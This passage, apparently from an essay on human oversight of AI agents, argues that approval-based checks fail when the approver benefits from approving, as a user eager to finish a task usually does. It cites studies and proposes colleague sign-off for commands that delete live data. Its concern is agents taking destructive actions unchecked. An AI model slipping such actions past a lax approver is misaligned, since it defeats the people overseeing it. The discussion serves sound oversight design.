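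None of these measures will do much if the overseer has a reason to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody oversee an output if they benefit from its approval. Gaudeul and colleagues didn't vary what they paid people for, so their experiment can't show how much improving incentives would help. Excluding overseers who benefit from approval would also change how most people use agents, because the user who wants the task finished is usually the one who approves each step. A programming team could ask a colleague to approve any command that deletes live data. This would be far too slow for routine commands, but deletions of live data should be rare enough to make it practical.
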